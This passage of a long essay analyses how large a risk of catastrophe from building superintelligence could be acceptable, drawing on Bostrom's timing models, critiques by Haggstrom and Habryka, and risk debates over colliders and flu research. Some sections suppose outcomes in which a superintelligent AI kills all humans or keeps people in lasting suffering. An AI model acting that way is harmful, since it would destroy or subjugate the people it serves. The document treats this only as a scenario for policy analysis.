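Houlden then looked for the best length of pause, and originally found that not pausing was best in most cases. In the others, a five-year pause lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowered it to 0.27 percent. But in August 2025 Houlden reported that, because of an error, the code had found the best choice among pauses of similar length instead of the best overall. With the error corrected, pausing is also worthwhile in cases where the original results had no pause.

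Neither version includes uncertainty about how dangerous AI is. Houlden suggests that a pause could be valuable because it keeps options open while people learn more, and refers to work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) on the adoption of risky technology. If people are still learning about a danger that could cause irreversible harm, such as extinction, they have a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, since they can still launch it later.

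The value of waiting for information about the risk depends on the cutoff. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent. With Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent for growth alone, society should not launch at the average risk of 5 percent but should launch if it learns the risk is zero, so the information is worth waiting for. With Bostrom's undiscounted cutoff of 97 percent, society would launch whatever it learned, so waiting would make sense only if it made the system safer.

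### Can anyone choose the date?

The models assume that someone can set the launch date, but no single person or government can. Bostrom thinks that when superintelligence becomes possible depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment, which intense competition now drives. Company leaders or governments may have more control over a pause after that point. He considers three ways such a pause might happen.

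The leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he writes that any current lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the initial 3.6-month burst of safety progress in his model, but not for the full 1.3 years.

A government could order a longer pause, or allow deployment only after a system had met safety standards. Bostrom thinks standards might be better in theory, but officials could find them hard to define precisely. An international agreement could stop developers from moving to another country, but it would need strong enforcement and might become permanent. Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors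 check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe and none occurs, people may stop listening to them. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban. Officials might postpone the launch again each time the date arrived.

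Other dangers come from incomplete or badly designed rules. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret, and an exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military, which has less public oversight. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does little for safety. Countries might cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. Preventing this might require controls powerful enough to threaten political freedom. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly once it ended.

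A campaign for a pause might also intensify international competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic value, lead AI companies to play down the risks, or push some activists toward violence. The pause itself could cause a recession, and it would prolong the danger from existing AI systems and other threats that more advanced AI might reduce.

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader replied that many of these cases describe a failed pause, so they are not objections to one that works. The reader thought a real pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms, and would last until the world agreed that AI was safe or chose to take the risk. The reader is right that better design could prevent some of the problems. But people who call for a pause can't be sure of getting a well-designed one, so they have to consider what a bad one would do.

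Bostrom does not estimate the likelihood of these harms or include them in his calculations, but his model can be used to work out how serious they would have to be to outweigh the benefit of waiting. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, waiting nine years reduces it to 19 percent. The wait would still increase life expectancy unless its side effects pushed the final risk above about 38 percent. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best wait adds less than a year of expected life, so even a small side effect could outweigh it. These harms are therefore a much stronger argument against pausing when the risk is already fairly low. Bostrom also notes that an unsuccessful campaign could still do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

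### Haggstrom's reply

In his 2026 reply, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's approach as a whole rather than the details of the timing models. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and on that basis favors rushing toward superintelligence. He points out that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's model, even at a 95 percent risk.

That result holds only if safety work makes no progress and people don't discount the future. With progress of just 1 percent a year, the best choice in the same model is to wait 31 years. But at a risk of 50 percent and the same slow progress, the best choice is still to launch immediately, so Haggstrom's concern doesn't depend on the most extreme case.

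His main objection is that the model measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations or the survival of humanity, but Bostrom considers concern for others only among people now alive. He thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren and younger people might accept an earlier one for their parents. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out in this way, because it almost always favors a safer and later launch.

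Haggstrom calls Bostrom's explicit restriction to the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" and argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might take the results literally. Responding to similar criticism in the online discussion, Bostrom said he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible overall view, and that working out the consequences of one part at a time is useful.

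Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When another reader raised a related objection, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He added that the processes that decide AI's future will probably not be morally ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to ask how different groups might want to influence them. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without asking the people whose lives are at risk.

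## Where the probability of catastrophe comes from

The models that produce cutoffs assume a risk of catastrophe rather than estimate it. Jones uses yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as illustrations, and Bostrom runs his model for a range of starting risks. Scientists have estimated the risk of disaster from particle colliders using physics and billions of years of natural collisions, and from research on enhanced flu viruses using records of laboratory accidents. AI has no such record and no agreed theory, so the figures AI researchers have offered are judgments.

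### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at very high energy. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recounts how press stories raised the possibility that the machine would destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate.

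Physicists gave most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for such a disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, their stable form must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make them. The physicists considered each one unlikely. A positive charge is far more plausible, and a positive strangelet would repel other nuclei and stop growing.

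Physicists also checked the theory against cosmic rays, whose heavy nuclei have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. If N comparable collisions have happened safely in nature and the collider will produce n, the chance of disaster at the collider is at most about n/N. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The Moon has had about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, but most had much less energy than RHIC's. Only about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions involved a nucleus as heavy as gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy, which would give a bound of one in a million. The bound is weaker still because a strangelet made on the Moon would usually be moving fast and might break up in the soil, while one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be nearly at rest.

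Another team, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from those collisions would drift into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, converted both teams' bounds into expected deaths, using a world population of 6 billion:

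| Evidence and assumptions | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favorable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, middle case | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar's team called its main bound on the risk safe and stringent. Kent replied that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. De Rujula thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but this is the ordinary way to compare an unlikely large loss with a likely small one, and every model of acceptable catastrophe depends on it.

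Kent stressed that the bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The evidence is consistent with zero risk, which is what current theory implies. He argued that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was that high. For comparison, British rules for nuclear waste required the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group to stay below about one in a million. Scaled up from roughly five deaths to 6 billion, the same standard would permit a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 10¹⁵.

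Critics objected that Kent had counted the risk but not the benefits of the physics. He agreed in part, since a discovery might one day save many lives and justify a looser standard. But RHIC's defenders had argued that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits justified it. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and wrote that they would not attempt a "risk analysis" or decide what risk was acceptable.

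### Posner's balance sheet

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, attempted a cost-benefit analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) sets out the arithmetic. Posner assumed that RHIC would produce benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, these benefits were worth $400 million more than the collider's cost of $1.7 billion.

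He then valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion by assigning $50,000 to each of 6 billion people and doubling the total to allow for future lives. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss over ten years was about $500 million, which reduced RHIC's net value from $400 million to minus $100 million.

These inputs imply a cutoff of about 1 in 13 million a year. This is much lower than the cutoffs for AI because the benefit is a modest amount of money instead of longer life for everyone. The cutoff also depends heavily on the inputs. Posner's $50,000 per life is far below the usual VSL, and Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for using it persuasive. At $2 million per life, which Posner uses for more likely disasters, the cutoff falls to about 1 in 500 million a year, almost exactly the main bound from exploding stars. If the benefits were $200 million a year instead of $250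 million, RHIC would not be worth building even with no risk.

The probability is no better established, because Posner chose a figure between the two teams' bounds and so treated an upper limit on the risk as the risk itself. With the bound from exploding stars, the expected loss drops from $500 million to $10 million, and building RHIC is again worthwhile. Parson thinks the exercise is useful because it forces people to ask what a collider is for, but doubts that anyone would ever decide the matter with numbers this flexible. The Harvard physicist Gary Feldman told The Harvard Crimson that the strangelet risk was too close to zero for risk-benefit analysis to help.

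Posner also worried that the four physicists had an interest in seeing the experiments go ahead. He cited a proposal by the physicist Francesco Calogero for two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and the other to try to prove that the experiments were dangerous. Kapusta considers Posner's concern legitimate but defends the physicists' independence, pointing out that they had rarely worked together and that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations. RHIC began running in 2000, and Parson reports that no one had seen a strangelet there by the time of his review.

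### Accidents with flu viruses

Researchers who study dangerous viruses can estimate the risk of an accident from data on past laboratory infections. The dispute is over "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters hope the results will improve vaccines and help health agencies recognize dangerous strains early.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year that a laboratory does such research, according to a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*. They expected a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The figure of 2,000 requires a death toll of 20 million, so the summary's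 2 million is probably a misprint.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done some of the experiments, started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his laboratory. He concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Fouchier argued in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (2015) that critics needed to examine the assumptions behind such influential estimates more rigorously.

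Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret a record without infections. American laboratories that handled the most strictly regulated germs reported no accidental viral infections from 2004 to 2010. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered that if no infections occur in n laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could be anywhere from zero to 3/n. For example, 300 laboratory-years without an infection would be consistent with a yearly rate of up to 1 percent. They added that high-security laboratories in several other countries had had infections, and that laboratories often fail to report them. This is a strong argument against inferring a tiny risk from the record alone. An estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years has to come almost entirely from assumptions about how well the precautions work, because no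 record could be long enough to test it.

The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned an independent assessment of its risks and benefits. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, received the $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm presented its method in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), a set of slides for the federal advisory board on biosecurity. It calculated accident risk as the chance of an infection outside the laboratory, times the chance that an outbreak escapes local control, times the number of resulting deaths. Most accidents would either cause no infection outside the laboratory or be contained locally.

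The assessment examined how much more risk an experiment would pose than work on natural strains, and what scientists could learn from it that they couldn't learn by safer methods. Both comparisons matter for a cutoff, because a vaccine can't justify any extra risk if a safer experiment would also lead to it.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's estimate of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic. A pandemic of a natural flu strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying the two low figures, and the two high ones, gives a range of 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year. The firm considered deliberate misuse about as dangerous as accidents, so including it would roughly double these numbers.

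Suppose better vaccines from the research saved an average of 1,000 more lives a year than safer methods could. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved at a yearly risk of 0.005 percent. That is inside the range of 0.002 to 0.1 percent, so even someone who knew the benefit exactly couldn't tell from these figures whether to allow the work.

The firm had to interview laboratory staff to fill gaps in the published evidence. Two of its scientists later called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen (Ritterson and Casagrande, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017). Outside reviewers had little time. Klotz wrote that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he examined only the chapter on accidents (*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, 2015).

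### Judgments about AI

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". TIME reported in October that another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, put the risk at about 50 percent. Surveys of the wider field have produced lower estimates. In a large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, depending on the wording of the question. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so researchers' views may have changed.

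The figures fall on both sides of the published cutoffs. A risk of 10 percent is twice Jones's cutoff for faster growth alone, but well below his 29 percent cutoff for growth with a halved death rate. A risk of 50 percent is above both but below Bostrom's undiscounted 97 percent.

However, Hubinger's figure and a cutoff measure different things. His is the chance of extinction within ten years, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds a sufficiently dangerous system in that time. A cutoff applies to the risk if society builds one. If there were only a 50 percent chance of such a system within the decade, an overall risk of 10 percent would mean a 20 percent risk from building it. The same researcher could also give a much lower figure for a launch after 20 more years of safety work.

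When experts disagree widely, the combined estimate depends heavily on how their numbers are averaged. Suppose two equally credible experts put the risk of catastrophe from a launch at 1 percent and 50 percent. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected-utility calculation uses the ordinary average, 25.5 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which is about 7 percent. The choice between the two averages can matter more than most refinements to the cutoff.

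Scientists have previously given numbers without a calculation behind them. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no such probability in the physicists' written analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had invented the figure and that it was far too large.

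Some skeptics reject the AI figures altogether. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the problem is the framing, not the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists wrongly assume the people who build a technology know best how dangerous it is. That is a good reason to give a developer's estimate less weight, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead still has to treat the risk as above or below the cutoff, even without naming a figure.

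The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how worried to be, and thinks this uncertainty is a reason for more people to study the problem. He notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. That figure comes from multiplying a probability by a number of lives, a calculation that De Rujula called absurd.

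### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculated risk of one in a billion is only as reliable as the calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about safety arguments for colliders. If an argument shows that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

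Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1 in 10 million to the total risk, about a hundred times as much as the original estimate. A second, independent argument would help much more than a more precise version of the original calculation, which would hardly change the total.

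The collider debate shows that such flaws do occur. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. Dar's team wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Kent's own paper gave one of the bounds as twice its correct value, an error he corrected in 2015.

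Errors in the physics would matter more than slips like these. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent examined how unusual properties of strangelets could invalidate the bounds. If strangelets formed only at rest, the Moon's survival would be little evidence of safety. If they decayed after a small fraction of a second, they would disappear before reaching a star but might still last long enough to do harm at RHIC.

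Jaffe and colleagues replied that these possibilities would weaken the astronomical evidence without making a dangerous strangelet any more likely. A disaster would still require several separate theoretical arguments to fail at once. This is a good defense if the arguments are separate, but Kent pointed out that the astronomical bounds also depend on theory, so a single mistake about strange matter could undermine both the bounds and the theoretical arguments.

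A commenter on Schneier (2009), *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, mocked this kind of reasoning with the claim that a pencil dropped hard enough will turn all matter into pencils. If physicists have a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and the claim has a 1-in-10 chance of being true in that case, the risk is 1 in 100,000. The commenter thought this implied millions of expected deaths, but the correct number is 60,000. The example is absurd because of the 1-in-10 figure. People have dropped countless pencils, so the danger would be negligible even if every physicist's argument failed. The formula is useful only with a reasonable estimate of the risk that remains if the safety argument is wrong.

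For AI, the correction can go in either direction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents catastrophe as the expected result of building superintelligence. Someone might give such an argument a 30 percent chance of being sound, and put the risk at 90 percent if it is and 5 percent if it isn't. Their overall estimate would be 30.5 percent. Doubt about the argument tends to move both very low and very high estimates toward the middle, where many of the cutoffs lie.

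### Outcomes other than a cure or extinction

Most of the models count every failure as the death of everyone. To include failures that leave people alive, whether unharmed or in misery, let F stand for the expected utility of a failure. The cutoff then becomes

x* = (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − F).

When failure always means death, F is zero and this formula reduces to the original. The table applies the general formula to the 40-or-60 example, counting a year of misery as minus one good year.

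| What a failure would mean | F, in good years | Cutoff for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Half of failures leave people with their ordinary 40 years, half kill everyone | 20 | 50% |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 33% |
| One failure in ten brings 60 years of misery, the rest kill everyone | −6 | 30% |
| Half of failures bring 60 years of misery, half kill everyone | −30 | 22% |
| Every failure brings 60 years of misery | −60 | 17% |

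In the first row, a 50 percent chance of failure includes a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. This is less than the original 33 percent because some of the probability that would have gone to success goes to harmless failures instead. A figure like Hubinger's, which covers only the death of all humans, should therefore be compared with the 25 percent, not the 50.

Misery has no such natural limit, so even an unlikely outcome can dominate the calculation if it is bad enough. If one failure in ten brought each person suffering equal to 6,000 years of misery, because it was more intense or lasted much longer, F would be −600 and the cutoff would fall to 3 percent.

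This effect depends on people being unable to escape. A person who could leave such a life, or whom others could rescue, would lose much less than the loss assumed in the table. Lasting servitude or suffering would require a system that kept people alive even though it was inconvenient, or for some purpose of its own, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely that is. Gowers observes that the better people treat animals, the easier it is to hope that a superhuman AI would treat people well, though he adds that the hope may not be realistic.

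## What changes when future people count

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of one person in ten. Many people think the risk of extinction is far worse, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. How much worse depends on how much weight those generations get, and a weight of even 1 percent can reduce Bostrom's 97 percent cutoff to about 12 percent.

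### One person in ten, or a one-in-ten chance for everyone

The case for treating a single catastrophe and separate deaths alike is that each person's risk is the same. If nobody alive has a reason to prefer one to the other, it is hard to see why society should. Separate deaths may even be somewhat worse for the people alive, because some die while others are spared, and the survivors mourn. Bostrom has pointed out that a lottery with equal chances for everyone can still produce very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

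In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case that human extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe some people survive. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and could last far longer. If 1 percent of people survived, they could rebuild it.

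Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and that humanity's future is worth another 10,000 years of life for each person now alive. The certain death of one person in ten would then mean an average loss of four years per person and leave the future mostly intact. A 10 percent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of the same four years plus 1,000 years of the future, about 250 times as much.

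One reader of Bostrom's paper used this difference to argue against high cutoffs. Anyone who gives later generations even slight weight should prefer the certain death of half the population to a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. Almost nobody would kill half the population to give the other half 1,400 years of life, so the reader concluded that nobody should accept a 50 percent risk of killing everyone for the same gain. The comparison of the two losses is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow if deliberate killing is worse for reasons other than its consequences, as Bostrom suggests it may be.

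### Astronomical waste

Long before his model of life expectancy, Bostrom made one of the best-known arguments for putting future people first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many lives are lost if humanity settles space later than it could.

Bostrom's first premise is that space could support an enormous population. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. He says what matters is that the numbers are huge, not their exact values.

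He also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, since most people think present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle other stars could probably provide decent conditions. Finally, he assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a happy life counts just as much when many others exist or when it comes later.

Bostrom argues from these premises that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or delay technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, about as much as one percentage point of existential risk does. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage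 point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

That figure depends heavily on counting distant years equally. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 1 percent, so removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of only about a year. A lasting danger from other causes has a similar effect. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year forever, its expected future would be 1,000 years, and removing one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of about ten years. Bostrom says his argument can tolerate some discounting, but a figure in the millions of years requires a discount rate very close to zero and a civilization that becomes extremely safe.

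Bostrom also considered people who count only the living, and described the trade-off he would model in 2026. If nobody now alive could benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years to extinction, a loss he thought comparable to ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1 percent chance that some living people would survive long enough to benefit, perhaps for billions of years. They would have reason to want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely, because they could die of old age while waiting, whereas someone who counts all future people equally should always choose safety over speed.

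### Adding the future to the 97 percent model

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, but a rough version is easy to calculate. Let S be the value of all future people's lives, in years of life per person now alive. If the population stays constant and future people count fully, each year humanity survives adds about one year to S. A future of a million years then has an S of about 1,000,000, or 10,000 if future people count 1 percent as much as living people.

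People now have 40 + S years at stake. If superintelligence succeeds, the total rises to 1,400 + S, and if it fails, everything is lost. The cutoff becomes

x* = 1 − (40 + S)/(1,400 + S) = 1,360/(1,400 + S).

The last column of the table allows for waiting. It uses Bostrom's timing model, without discounting, and assumes that safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Value of the future (S), in years per living person | Cutoff if the choice is now or never | Highest risk at which launching now is better than waiting |
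|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 19% |
| 100 | 91% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.03% |

With the larger populations in *Astronomical Waste*, the cutoff is close to zero. If 10²³ people were alive at any given time over a billion years, S would be about 10²², and the acceptable risk would be about 1 in 10¹⁹.

Waiting longer to protect future people means that more people alive today die before the launch. If S is 10,000 and a launch today has a 20 percent risk, the best wait rises from eight months to about 24 years. The risk would then be less than 2 percent, but at the model's high death rate, 45 percent of the people now alive would have died.

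### When success would enlarge the future

The table assumes that humanity's future is equally valuable with or without superintelligence. If success would also make the future larger or better, the cutoff doesn't fall to zero. Let S₀ be the value of the future without the technology and S₁ its value after a success. When both are very large, the years of people now alive hardly matter, and the cutoff approaches

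1 − S₀/S₁.

The cutoff settles at about 9 percent if success makes the future 10 percent more valuable, and at 50 percent if success doubles the future's value.

This is why giving the future more weight raises the cutoff in Jones's model when AI increases the population by lowering death rates. In his case with very little discounting, S₁ is about 11 times S₀, which gives the cutoff of 91 percent.

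In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, the number of stars and the energy they provide limit the population, so longer lives alone would make S₁ only slightly larger than S₀. Jones also compares using AI now with never using it. If humanity could instead launch a safer system 50 years later, nearly all future generations would still live longer, so they would gain almost nothing from an early launch.

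People who care about the future have a better reason to accept some risk from superintelligence if it would reduce other threats to humanity. If it would prevent a 10 percent chance of extinction from war or engineered disease, S₀ is 10 percent lower than S₁, and the cutoff settles at about 10 percent. For someone who counts all future people, the acceptable risk from AI is roughly the other existential risk it would remove, plus some extra if it would also make the future better. This much risk is acceptable only if waiting would not make the launch safer.

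### The case for counting only living people

The best argument for the person-affecting view is that a loss has to be a loss for someone. Extinction would take years of life from everyone now alive, but people who never exist cannot lose the lives they might have had. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong anyone, even if the child would have been happy. On this view, people have strong duties to help those who exist, but no duty to create happy people.

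Any major decision changes which people are conceived, as Bostrom explained in 2003. The people alive in 2200 after an early launch would be different from those alive after a delay, so neither group could say that the other choice would have been better for them. This counts against the argument that future people's interests should count because those people will exist anyway.

By the same reasoning, a policy that left everyone in 2200 poor and sick would harm none of them, provided their lives were still worth living, because they would not exist without it. Most people think such a policy would still be wrong. Many also think it is bad to create a person who will only suffer, and it is hard to explain why future misery should count if future happiness doesn't.

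Supporters of the person-affecting view can answer that the impersonal view has worse consequences. Matthew Barnett, who supports faster AI development, objects that 10²³ potential people will always outweigh the living, whose interests become negligible by comparison. He says he would reject this reasoning even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, adds that outside debates about AI, people almost never ask him to consider the next billions of years.

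This is a serious objection to *Astronomical Waste*, which implies that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify withholding advanced technology, including medicine, for 10 million years. The objection is much weaker against giving the future moderate weight. If S is 10,000, the prospect of longer lives for people alive today still justifies a 12 percent risk when the choice is now or never. Barnett does not rely on a very high cutoff, and acknowledges that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

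### Habryka's objections to Bostrom's paper

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticized Bostrom's 2026 paper there for starting from the person-affecting view. He argued that this premise practically determines the answer, because if only the present generation matters and only AI can save it from death, then people today should obviously take an enormous gamble.

Habryka is right that counting future people affects the result more than any other input. Discounting at 5 percent a year lowers the cutoff from 97 percent to 32 percent, while giving full weight to a million years of future people lowers it to about 0.14 percent. But people who agree that future people count can still disagree about whether to launch now or wait for decades.

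He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose that in the year 1500 an elixir had a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing them all. Drinking it would have raised life expectancy from 40 years to 70, so it would have passed Bostrom's test, but probably nobody alive today would have been born. The test would have rejected the elixir only if its chance of success were below about 3 percent, so it gives little protection to later generations, including our own.

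Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without fully accepting it, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* and other papers. He argued that the impersonal view is even further from how governments make decisions, and asked whether those papers deserved the same criticism. Habryka answered that he liked the papers and thought they came closer to actual and good decision-making.

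Bostrom's defense justifies the calculation better than it justifies some of his wording. Habryka pointed out that the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. When Bostrom replied that the title limits the paper to considerations for existing people, Habryka said that existing people also care about humanity's future. Bostrom's calculation leaves out that concern, though a person-affecting calculation could include it, since people lose something when their hopes for humanity are disappointed.

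### How much do people care about distant generations?

Habryka's evidence for this concern includes nuclear waste rules that cover the coming centuries and climate policies that cover the coming decades. He was also confident that politicians would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such problems than on services for current citizens, and often leave large debts to later generations. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about the living, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

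Barnett argued that people's behavior shows little concern for the distant future. They save as if later years matter less, have fewer children than ever, and keep burning fossil fuels despite decades of climate warnings. Nearly all political debate is about people alive now.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who doesn't want children may still want humanity to continue. One person's choices also have almost no effect on the climate or the risk of extinction, so even people who care deeply may do little unless others act too. Habryka added that governments focus on the near term partly because the distant future is so hard to predict. This is less of an excuse for neglecting extinction, since extinction would predictably leave a country with no future.

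Barnett also cited a survey study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who asked people to make comparisons like Parfit's. When asked in the simplest way, most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. More people did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. The first result supports Barnett's claim about what people ordinarily have in mind, but the second suggests that they might care more if they were actually deciding whether to risk extinction.

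If people valued humanity's future as much as their own remaining 40 years, S in the formula would be 40, and the cutoff would fall only from 97 percent to 94 percent. They would have to value humanity's future 33 times as much as those 40 years to bring the cutoff down to 50 percent. Barnett is therefore right that ordinary concern for humanity's future would not outweigh the prospect of 1,400 years of life.

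If people discount their own later years, however, moderate concern for humanity's future matters much more. At a discount rate of 3 percent, valuing that future as much as one's own remaining life lowers the cutoff from 44 percent to 28 percent, and valuing it five times as much lowers the cutoff to 12 percent.

### Future minds that are not human

The calculations so far treat human extinction as the loss of everything valuable in the future. But an AI that killed everyone might create a civilization, and some supporters of faster AI development argue that this civilization could be valuable too. If AI minds can be happy, and future happiness counts no matter who feels it, human extinction might be a smaller loss.

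Suppose that this civilization would be worth a fraction f of the human future it replaced. The cutoff is then

x* = 1,360/(1,400 + (1 − f) × S).

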